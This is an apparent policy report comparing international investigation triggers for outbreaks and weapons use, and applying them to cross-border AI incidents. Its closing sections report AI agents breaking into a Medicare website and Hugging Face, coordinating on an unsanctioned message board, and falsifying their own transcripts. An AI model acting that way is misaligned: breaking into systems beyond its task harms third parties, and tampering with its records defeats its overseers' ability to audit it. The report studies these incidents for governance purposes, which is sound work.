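| IHR | Yes, for possible international emergencies | WHO must seek verification | No investigation on site | No |
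| Secretary-General's Mechanism | No | Recommended within 24 hours | Strong presumption if warranted | No |
| Draft BWC protocol | Facilities, but not outbreaks | Yes | Unless blocked, for three of five kinds of request | Required, but the host decides how much |
| Challenge inspection | No report of the suspicion required | No approval needed | On request, unless blocked | Required by treaty, with protection for unrelated secrets |
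| Test ban treaty | Stations transmit data | Within 96 hours | No, needs 30 of 51 votes | Required by treaty after approval |
| Moscow Mechanism | No | No approval needed | When enough states ask | Promised, but not legally binding |
| Annex 13 | Yes | No approval needed | Yes, by the host state | Other states closely involved may take part |

The Independent Panel's proposal would have let WHO decide whether to launch an investigation, but access for its investigators would have been automatic. Under NTI's proposed Joint Assessment Mechanism, the UN Secretary-General would decide whether to launch an investigation, and the host country would decide whether to grant access.

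Rules called "automatic" also differ in whether they begin with an event or a request. Under Annex 13, the accident itself triggers the investigation. The challenge inspection and the Moscow Mechanism still require a government to make a request, though they remove most of the obstacles after that.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Governments have had serious suspicions about chemical weapons since 1997, so the lack of requests for challenge inspections needs an explanation. A good test is Syria, where the United States, France and the United Kingdom bombed sites that they linked to chemical weapons on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice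 of one of the targets.

Russia had vetoed inquiries into Syria in the Security Council, but to stop an inspection in the Executive Council it would have needed 30 other members to join it. Syria had joined the convention in 2013 and would have had to admit the team. The three governments were publicly accusing Syria and could have used the strongest trigger in arms control against it, but they chose military force.

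For the states that carried out the air strikes, an inspection would have posed risks that the strikes did not. A request has to name a place and set out the concern, which may reveal what an intelligence service knows and how. The inspected state then has up to several days to prepare between the first notice and access to the site. If inspectors found nothing, Syria could have presented the result as proof of compliance, even if it had moved the evidence beforehand. The OPCW had visited one of the bombed sites, a research centre at Barzah, twice in 2017 and reported no activity that conflicted with the convention.

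Any state that requests a challenge inspection faces other risks. The Council reviews each request for abuse, and the accused state can respond by requesting an inspection of a military laboratory or chemical plant that the accuser would prefer to keep private. Members can also take milder steps, such as asking another state for clarification, which it must provide within ten days, or relying on the OPCW's routine inspections and its fact-finding mission in Syria. The longer members go without a challenge inspection, the more dramatic the first request becomes, which gives governments another reason to try something else.

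Despite this evidence, the challenge inspection may still be useful as a deterrent. A government considering a hidden stockpile has to allow for the possibility that a rival will request an inspection, and nobody can count the programmes that this may have discouraged. But the deterrent weakens if governments come to believe that no one will ever request one.

Governments would be just as reluctant to use a biological version, and without routine inspections the accuser would have less evidence. The Moscow Mechanism suggests one way to make accusations easier, since ten or more governments share the accusation and none has to reveal secret intelligence. Annex 13 avoids the problem because an accident triggers an investigation without an accusation. To copy it, governments would have to agree on a description of a triggering outbreak that health officials could recognise within days, and accept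 that most investigations would find a natural cause.

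## Arguments for automatic triggers and for political discretion

Supporters of automatic triggers argue that an investigation should start whenever an outbreak meets defined criteria. This would send teams to many natural outbreaks, but supporters can argue that it is justified because evidence of an outbreak's origin decays, political decisions to investigate are slow and selective, and a routine investigation implies no accusation. Supporters of political discretion want somebody to judge each case. They can argue that most unusual outbreaks are natural, that states can make requests in bad faith, that a government afraid of inspectors may report less, and that investigators need the host country's cooperation.

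### The case for automatic triggers

Much of the evidence disappears over time as patients recover or die, markets sell their animals and hospitals discard samples. The experts who investigated the "yellow rain" allegations saw most of the alleged victims too late. But some evidence lasts much longer. A frozen sample can preserve a pathogen's genome for years, and trade records helped inspectors expose Iraq's biological weapons programme long after the purchases.

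A more serious objection is that an automatic trigger saves only the time before an investigation is launched. In Syria in 2013, the launch took two days, but getting a team into the country took five months. For COVID-19, 110 days passed between WHO's declaration of an emergency and the World Health Assembly's request for an inquiry, and another 240 before the joint mission began. A trigger tied to the declaration would have saved at most the first 110 days, less than a third of the total.

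A trigger also cannot respond to an outbreak that nobody has noticed. In 2026 American officials did not learn of an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) until it had crossed a border, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an article on international health law. The article attributes the delay to cuts in American aid, which eliminated the jobs of thousands of community health workers who had acted as an early warning system.

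The claim that political decisions are slow and selective is truer of votes than of decisions by one official. The Secretary-General investigated Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran although both superpowers were opposed. One official can also act quickly. Uganda confirmed its first Ebola case of the 2026 outbreak on 15 May, and WHO's Director-General declared an international emergency two days later. According to Völkerrechtsblog, this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the Emergency Committee. But declaring an emergency is easier than sending investigators, because it does not suggest that a government has something to hide.

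An automatic rule can also be selective. Suppose it required an investigation after twenty laboratory-confirmed cases of an unknown disease. A country with many good laboratories would reach that number quickly, while a country with few might never reach it, even with hundreds of patients. The people who write the rule decide which outbreaks count, and the affected country's own health officials usually supply the facts. The rule would still prevent governments from making exceptions for their allies once those facts were public.

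The idea that a routine inquiry implies no accusation comes from civil aviation, where investigators examine every serious accident and the public does not take this as a sign of guilt. WHO's emergency declarations imply no accusation either, yet governments often respond to them by restricting travel and trade. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that close to a quarter of states imposed such restrictions against WHO's recommendations during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. She argues that the power to declare an emergency can unintentionally provoke them. Calling an inquiry routine would not stop other governments from treating it as a warning.

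Frequent investigations would probably reduce the stigma of being investigated. If twenty teams went out every year and nearly all found a natural cause, people could infer little about the host from a visit, whereas a visit would look like an accusation if the rule were so narrow that a team went out only once in five years. Designers of a trigger therefore have to choose between limiting unnecessary visits and making each visit less damaging to the host.

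### The case for discretion

Attacks and accidents are rare, which is a good reason to filter events before investigating them. In October 2026, two travellers who had passed through Uganda tested positive for Ebola, one in Nigeria and one in Kenya, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). At least one had been in the DRC, where the disease was spreading fast, and health officials suspected the same of the other. A rule that required an investigation whenever a disease appeared outside its usual region would have applied in both countries, even though an official who knew the travellers' routes would have seen no need for one.

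A better rule could exclude patients who had recently been in an affected area. But every such exception creates a gap that an attacker could exploit by using an infected traveller or choosing a target that such travellers often visit. People can notice a suspicious detail that a rule's drafters did not foresee, such as the balloons and parachutes in Burma in 1993. This supports having an expert look at each case, but not necessarily a diplomat or a council of governments.

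A government could also use an automatic trigger in bad faith to have inspectors sent to a rival's laboratories, and the visit might make the accusation seem more credible. Jakob and colleagues warn that unfounded allegations can raise doubts about whether the accused state complies with its obligations. They also expect disinformation, some of it generated by AI, to complicate future investigations.

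Political discretion offers less protection against abusive accusations than it seems to. Russia aired its claims about Ukrainian laboratories at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting and in the Security Council although nobody had agreed to investigate them. An accused state may even be better off with an investigation, as Armenia evidently thought in 1992. A trigger based on events would also not require a request, so a hostile government would have to fabricate evidence, such as hospital records, to start an investigation. The problem with challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention has so far been too little use rather than abuse. This is only modestly reassuring, because that treaty lets members penalise abusive requests, and a biological rule without such a penalty might attract more of them.

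Discretion might also help win the host's cooperation. A Secretary-General who can choose when and how publicly to ask might obtain visas that a government would refuse in response to a formal demand. Jakob and colleagues expect long negotiations when another state has requested the investigation. They note that friction can arise even when the host made the request, because local police or health officials may be investigating the same event.

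But these are mainly reasons for flexibility about entry, not about whether to open an inquiry. Discretion over the launch also lets the host bargain by offering a limited visit in return for no formal investigation. Under an automatic rule, the Secretary-General could tell the host that the inquiry was compulsory and implied no suspicion. That might make it easier for the host to agree, but the host could still refuse to cooperate, as Russia did with the Moscow Mechanism's inquiry into Chechnya, which it could not stop.

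### What it costs to report an outbreak

Automatic triggers might lead governments to report less, which would be a serious problem because the facts that start an investigation often come from the host country. International investigations into the origin of outbreaks have been too rare to show how they affect reporting. The best evidence concerns travel and trade restrictions, which also penalise governments for being open.

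These penalties have a long history. According to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, WHO's members began revising the International Health Regulations in 1995 after states complied with them unevenly during outbreaks of cholera in Peru in 1991, plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995. The revision was meant to get affected countries to report more and other countries to impose fewer unwarranted restrictions.

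Uganda's experience in 2026 shows that the problem remains. Within days of WHO's emergency declaration, the United States barred entry to travellers from Uganda, the DRC and South Sudan. Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Jordan, the Bahamas and Taiwan also imposed restrictions, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). In June the United States urged European governments to follow its example before the football World Cup (The Straits Times, *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup*, 2026).

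Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths before its outbreak officially ended on 27 August. The DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Ugandan officials said international agencies had hurt the country's tourism by reporting its figures together with the DRC's. Diana Atwine, the health ministry's senior official, said blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly" (New Vision's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026)).

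WHO's Director-General asked governments to reconsider their restrictions. In May PAHO (2026) had advised that such measures usually come from fear, have no basis in science and push people towards unmonitored border crossings. Uganda has suffered from restrictions itself, yet it suspended direct flights and bus and boat crossings to the DRC, and in October it barred travellers who had been there from passing through Uganda. Governments that report an outbreak can therefore hardly count on others to show restraint.

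Openness also brought some help. On 12 June, the day of Atwine's statement, the International Organization for Migration gave Uganda about $199,000 worth of thermal scanners and other equipment for its main airport. The American government, which had barred travellers from Uganda, supported the donation.

The cost of reporting an outbreak is hard to separate from the cost of the outbreak itself. Hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests during the SARS epidemic of 2003, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Fear of the disease would have kept some of those guests away even without official restrictions. A government that kept quiet might have delayed the loss, but it would also have risked a larger epidemic.

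*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) provides better evidence, using reports of meningitis from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost about $55, too much for many of them, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. The incentive changed in 1996, when an international group led by WHO began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show weekly cases had passed a set threshold.

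Reporting changed as these incentives would suggest. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by 5 percentage points a year from 1989 to 1995 and rose by about 6 points a year from 1997 to 2002. Laxminarayan and colleagues also compared meningitis with measles, which neither policy affected. In that comparison, the fall was 3.4 points a year and only weakly significant, while the rise remained strong. They caution that a study of this kind cannot prove causation, and WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine programme began.

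The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Saudi Arabia would hardly have believed a country in the belt that reported no cases, while a country with only a few cases could hide them more easily. This suggests that a biological trigger might work poorly, because it would have to catch small, early outbreaks in places where nobody expects the disease.

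*Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found evidence that both unwillingness to report and lack of capacity contributed to delays. In January 2025 WHO warned of suspected Marburg virus disease in Tanzania. The health minister said that all samples had tested negative, but within about a week the president confirmed the outbreak (The Star, 2025). Ten people died, eight of them before the confirmation, according to *Tanzania 2025*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The initial denial could have resulted from an honest laboratory error, so the case does not prove concealment.

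Many delays in reporting outbreaks come from a lack of staff. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists from 19 countries and territories. Half said a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, more than said so of any other barrier. Forty of the 56 said training would have a high impact on improving reporting. Economic and reputational worries also affected reporting. The sample was small, and many respondents worked in local or provincial offices, so they may have known little about how ministers decide what to tell WHO.

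A government that knows its laboratory caused an outbreak has reason to hide it, whatever the triggering rule. An automatic trigger would mainly discourage reporting by governments that don't know the cause or that have unrelated secrets to protect. It would discourage them less if it could also use reports from doctors, journalists and foreign laboratories. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that WHO's access to such sources makes hiding an outbreak less worthwhile, and cites SARS as an example. The meningitis study suggests also giving countries useful help, such as vaccines or laboratory support, when they report the facts that start an investigation.

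### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers makes the arguments about false alarms and politics easier to compare. Suppose that 200 unusual outbreaks occur each year and that one of them is not natural. A loose trigger catches 90 per cent of non-natural outbreaks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of natural ones. In an average year, it leads to 0.9 missions to non-natural outbreaks and 19.9 to natural ones. About 4 per cent of the roughly 21 missions therefore go to a non-natural outbreak.

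A stricter trigger misses more real cases, flagging 60 per cent of them, but it flags only 2 per cent of natural ones. It leads to about 5 missions a year, about 13 per cent of which go to real cases.

Suppose a council votes on every outbreak the loose trigger flags and approves a quarter of them regardless of merit. The chance of investigating the real case falls from 90 to 22.5 per cent. Accuracy does not improve, because the vote removes real and natural cases in the same proportion. The table also includes a vote that follows the evidence, approving 80 per cent of flagged real cases and 20 per cent of flagged natural ones. A third kind of vote favours states responsible for outbreaks, as might happen if they had powerful allies, and approves 10 per cent of flagged real cases and 25 per cent of flagged natural ones.

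| Rule | Missions a year | Chance of investigating the real case | Share of missions that go to a real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose trigger alone | 20.8 | 90% | 4.3% |
| Strict trigger alone | 4.6 | 60% | 13.1% |
| Loose trigger, vote regardless of merit | 5.2 | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Loose trigger, vote that follows the evidence | 4.7 | 72% | 15.3% |
| Loose trigger, vote that protects the guilty | 5.1 | 9% | 1.8% |

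The last four rules send about the same number of missions but differ greatly in what they catch. Adding a vote therefore helps only if votes follow the evidence, in which case it does better than the strict trigger on both measures. Otherwise, governments that want fewer missions should tighten the trigger instead. The Security Council's record on following the evidence is mixed. In the 2022 vote on Russia's complaint, several abstaining members cited weak evidence, but in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of an inquiry that was about to blame its ally.

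In the example, the loose trigger leads to about 16 more missions a year than the strict one and catches 0.3 more real cases, or one extra real case for every 54 extra missions. That could be worthwhile if the case were the start of a pandemic, but not if it were a small leak that the host had already contained. If a real case came only once in ten years, the loose trigger would still lead to about 20 missions a year, and fewer than one in 200 would go to a real case.

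It would also strain the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which has no permanent team. Under the existing guidelines, the Secretary-General selects three laboratories for each mission. Two analyse the samples, and the third can settle a disagreement. Jakob and colleagues counted 92 nominated laboratories in November 2024, so 21 missions a year would keep many of them busy, mostly with natural outbreaks.

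Finally, the example assumes that the trigger does not affect reporting. If fear of missions led governments to hide a third of real cases completely, the loose trigger would catch 60 per cent of all real cases instead of 90. That is no better than a strict trigger that caused no concealment, and it would take more than four times as many missions. No one knows whether concealment would be anywhere near that high.

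### Designs that combine rules and judgement

A "launch unless blocked" rule is the compromise closest to an automatic trigger. It stops abstentions from defeating a request, but it screens requests poorly, because governments that abstain when in doubt would let bad requests through as readily as good ones.

The larger the majority needed to block an investigation, the fewer states it takes to keep a request alive. In a council of 51 states where blocking takes three quarters of all members, any 13 can do so by not voting against the request. This protects a small state with a well-founded suspicion of a powerful one, but also a powerful state that makes a false accusation and has twelve supporters on the council. The rule therefore needs a check on the evidence before the vote and a penalty for abuse afterwards. It would suit alleged weapons use better than unexplained outbreaks, because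 a government has to make the request and may not want to accuse anyone.

An independent technical gatekeeper would let scientists decide whether to investigate. A panel of epidemiologists and microbiologists could apply published criteria to each flagged outbreak and order an investigation when the outbreak met the criteria. In the invented example, a competent panel would decide in the same way as the vote that follows the evidence. Its members might still disagree about ambiguous cases, but they would have less reason than diplomats to consider whether the host country was an ally.

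Governments would have to trust the panel, though, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism shows why some might not. According to Jakob and colleagues, 47 of the 92 laboratories nominated to it are in the UN's Western European and Others Group, while Latin America and the Caribbean have one. UNODA keeps the names and nationalities of its experts confidential, partly for their security. Secrecy may protect panel members from pressure, but it also stops governments from checking for bias. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the panel's criteria and reasons, require members from every region and keep individual votes secret.

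The panel should also avoid methods that outsiders cannot check. Participants in a series of workshops for the mechanism's laboratories discussed this problem in relation to new automated tests, whose results may be scientifically useful but hard to defend in a political dispute. A computer model that scored how suspicious outbreaks were would have the same weakness if nobody could explain its scores.

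Another option is to start with a small inquiry that can be expanded. The standing team in NTI's proposed Joint Assessment Mechanism would routinely monitor biological risks so that it could recognise abnormal events, but it would assess an outbreak only at the Secretary-General's request. An automatic version would require the team to review every outbreak that met set criteria and to report within a fixed time, using published genomes, health data and satellite images. The Secretary-General or a panel would then decide whether to send investigators.

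An automatic trigger would work well for a desk review, which does not need the host's consent and costs much less than a mission. Twenty-one such reviews a year might need only a modest team. Other governments would have less reason to react to a desk review than to the arrival of inspectors, although a leak could still hurt the host. The weak point is the decision to widen the inquiry, where political pressure could return. Setting a fixed deadline for that decision and publishing the team's findings would help. Governments could also adopt a rule that the inquiry widens on the team's recommendation unless a large majority objects.

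An automatic duty to preserve evidence would let this urgent step begin before the contentious decision about whether to seek entry. Once an outbreak met the criteria, the host would have to keep patient samples, hospital records, animal specimens and the records of nearby laboratories for a set period while others made that decision. The Guidelines and Procedures already recommend something similar for alleged weapons use, but a general duty would also cover accidents and unexplained outbreaks. Nobody would have to accuse the host, and a false alarm would require little more than freezer space and some paperwork.

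The host would still control the evidence. A guilty government could destroy a laboratory's records or replace its samples, possibly without anyone outside the country noticing. Keeping sealed duplicates in a foreign or international laboratory would make this harder. The host could send them with a digital record of everyone who had handled them, a method that the mechanism's laboratories have discussed for investigations. The host could still choose not to collect some evidence, but it could not secretly change what it had already handed over.

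Some governments would object to sending samples abroad. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that in 2008 Indonesia demanded access to vaccines as a condition for sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu. The same issue has delayed the annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement. A preservation rule could avoid part of the dispute if the foreign laboratory had to keep the duplicates sealed until the host agreed to their use or an authorised investigation began. The rule could also guarantee laboratory help, or vaccines where they exist, to a host that deposited samples. A government with an unexplained outbreak would then have a reason to preserve the evidence, even before it decided whether to let investigators in.

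## How the rules would apply to cross-border AI incidents

No international body has an established power to investigate when an AI system in one state causes harm or a serious security breach in another. The Security Council could take up such an event as a threat to peace, but it has no procedure for doing so. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, reviews research and has no mandate to investigate particular incidents. As of late 2026, the existing rules are mostly national and deal mainly with who must report an incident.

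### Notice without an inquiry

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This report only notifies the Commission, but the Act separately lets the Commission demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt the Commission to use these powers by issuing an alert, but the Commission decides whether to act, so the panel is a weak technical gatekeeper. The powers exist to enforce EU law, so they would be of little use to a government outside the EU.

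California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news service The Paypers. Both laws require developers to notify state officials, but neither entitles a foreign government to be told about an incident on its territory or to ask for an inquiry.

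SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer can count as an incident without any injury, but only if its conduct shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into a foreign government's website and hurt nobody, its developer probably wouldn't have to report it under this law.

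The United States and China have agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel within a week. The White House said it was for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

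In November Bessent described the arrangement as a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It therefore provides for notification but not investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

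The lack of a published threshold lets a government send a warning without conceding that an incident meets a legal definition, but it also lets a government keep quiet. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who had already exchanged minor alerts would probably find it easier to judge a serious one.

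Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a wider "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". One is that developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents", and another is that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. Neither gives anyone the power to open an inquiry after an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could include such a power. The government is putting the agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

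| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Deadline | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models tell the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | A notice, though the Commission may then evaluate the model |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers tell state officials | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | A notice |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers tell state officials | 72 hours | A notice |
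| US–China channel | Each government tells the other | None published | A notice |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Developers tell governments and the public | "Quick" | A notice, with expert checks on how developers manage risk |

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. These details come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which drew on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent accessed both public and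 non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the website had a weakness. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

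The Prime Minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine within the Australian government. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, starting on 12 August, would have saved about 26 days. It could not have shortened the first 54, because a reporting deadline usually starts when the developer discovers the incident. The IHR's 24-hour limit for notifying WHO has a similar weakness.

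Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Kobie (2026) quotes him in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* as saying the disclosure had taken "way too long". His government set up a taskforce and ordered its own agencies to carry out a rapid review.

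OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Australian analysts could compare this account with their own server records. But the agent's instructions, reasoning and attempts on other targets were in OpenAI's records, and Australia had no international procedure for obtaining them.

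### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July a much larger group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible, and many of the agents tried to cheat. People in many countries use the repository, but Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so the incident was less clearly international than the Medicare breach. The incident is relevant here because outside investigators examined it and published the terms they worked under.

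Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. These dates come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

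OpenAI itself invited the outside inquiry and gave access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR employees and one from Redwood investigated and reported on 26 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

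OpenAI helped to set the terms of the investigation, as China had when it negotiated the terms of the COVID-19 mission with WHO. OpenAI limited the period under review to 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could examine how the agents had behaved and reasoned, but not how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended or how well OpenAI had investigated it. Their visit was due to last two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and supplied many more records.

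METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. They also could not test the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

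Wijk and colleagues discuss a conflict in their position. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. WHO is in a similar position with governments.

### The Medicare case under four designs

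If the biological rules also covered AI incidents, Australia would be the state seeking an investigation in the Medicare case. The United States would be the host state, because investigators would need access to OpenAI's staff and records.

A WHO-style body could ask a government to verify an unofficial report and expect an answer within 24 hours. It would have had no report to verify in June or July, when even OpenAI seems not to have known of the breach. From August, an OpenAI employee could have alerted the body, if the law protected staff who did so. The body would then have asked the American government, which might have known no more than the Australian government did. Once OpenAI had informed American officials, they could have met their obligation by forwarding the company's account. The body would have had no right to check that account against the agent's records.

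A complaint to the Security Council would be even less promising. No treaty bans what the agent did, so Australia could not allege a treaty breach, as a BWC member can under Article VI. It could ask the Council to investigate under Article 34 of the UN Charter, but it would have to explain how a break-in at a statistics website might endanger international peace. Even if the proposal won nine votes, the United States could veto it. Australia might argue that the United States had to abstain as a party to the dispute, but the Council has hardly applied that rule since 1960. Australia would also have to accuse its closest military ally in public, which seems unlikely when it could discuss the break-in with OpenAI directly.

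A report to the Secretary-General would be more likely to lead to an investigation. Australia would not need anybody's vote, and OpenAI's admission would be stronger evidence than most states reporting a biological attack could offer. If Australia had reported the breach on 19 September, when the Prime Minister's office heard about it, the targets in the 1989 guidelines would have been a decision by 20 September and a team on its way two days later. The team could have started in Australia, where the host was willing, as UN experts did in Iran in the 1980s. It could not have continued into the United States unless both Washington and OpenAI agreed.

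The wording of the mandate could also prevent such a report from triggering an investigation. The Secretary-General's Mechanism covers the use of weapons, and nobody used the AI agent as a weapon. OpenAI gave it a research task, and it broke into the site on its own. A rule for AI incidents that applied only to deliberate attacks would exclude the Medicare breach, just as the Secretary-General's mandate excludes accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk.

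Under a "launch unless blocked" rule, an inquiry would probably survive the vote. If stopping it took three quarters of all members, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States would have to persuade most of the council to vote openly against investigating a breach that OpenAI had admitted. Getting access after the vote would be harder. A treaty would bind the American government, which would need a domestic law to make OpenAI admit inspectors and hand over its records, and the company could challenge their demands in court. Australia might also hesitate to make the first request, as governments have with challenge inspections.

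| Design | Earliest realistic start | Where it would stall |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-style request for verification | August, if an employee raised the alarm; otherwise 10 September | The host state could pass on the company's account without letting anyone check it |
| Complaint to the Security Council | After 10 September, with no deadline | No agreed breach to allege, little threat to peace, and an American veto |
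| Report to the Secretary-General | About 20 September | The mandate if it required an attack, otherwise access to OpenAI |
| Launch unless blocked | Within a day or so of a request | Enforcing access against a private company |

None of the four designs would have prevented the first weeks of delay, because Australia could not request an inquiry into a breach it had not noticed. In a biological event, patients usually reveal that something has happened even when nobody knows the cause, but the Medicare site's operators recognised no signs of the breach. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim found the intrusion before the developer did. A triggering rule for AI incidents would therefore have to accept reports from both developers and victims.

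### How AI evidence differs from biological evidence

When a company holds the evidence, an international team may need the company's consent as well as the host government's. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's invitation was enough to let the investigators in. In another case, a government might agree to an inquiry that the company resisted, or object on security grounds to one that the company accepted. Private laboratories and hospitals also hold evidence about outbreaks, but investigators can learn a good deal about an outbreak from patients and animals elsewhere, whereas the full record of an AI agent's actions may exist only on its developer's computers.

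Unlike blood or soil samples, logs do not decay, and a developer can copy them exactly without using up the original. The copies might take up a lot of storage, but they would not need a freezer or a permit to cross a border. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records nearly two months later, by which time a patient with an infection would probably have recovered or died. A duty to preserve evidence could therefore work better for AI incidents than for outbreaks.

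The same records are easy to delete or alter, and in the Hugging Face case the agents tried to tamper with theirs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, in each case as a small experiment. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the message board but could not rule it out. By 19 July other OpenAI agents had gained administrative control of the computers that held the board, and OpenAI copied it for the investigators the next day. That later intrusion was outside the inquiry's scope, so the investigators could not check whether those agents had changed anything.

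The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and sometimes described malicious conduct too charitably. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. An international inquiry would face the same difficulty unless it had many more people or a model it trusted from another developer.

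The severity of an AI incident may be easier to measure than the origin of an outbreak. Investigators can count the systems an agent entered, the files it copied and the hours a service was down, so a numerical trigger is more practical than it is for outbreaks. But the first estimate often comes from the developer, as it did in the Medicare case, and it may change. Hollingworth reported that the Medicare incident might also have compromised three other Australian government systems.

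A trigger based on harm could also miss the most informative cases. The Medicare breach seems to have done little direct damage, but it showed that an agent would break into a government system to complete an ordinary research task. The agent's conduct is a better trigger for catching such cases than the number of files it took. Public health rules may similarly require doctors to report a single case of certain diseases before anyone knows whether it will spread.

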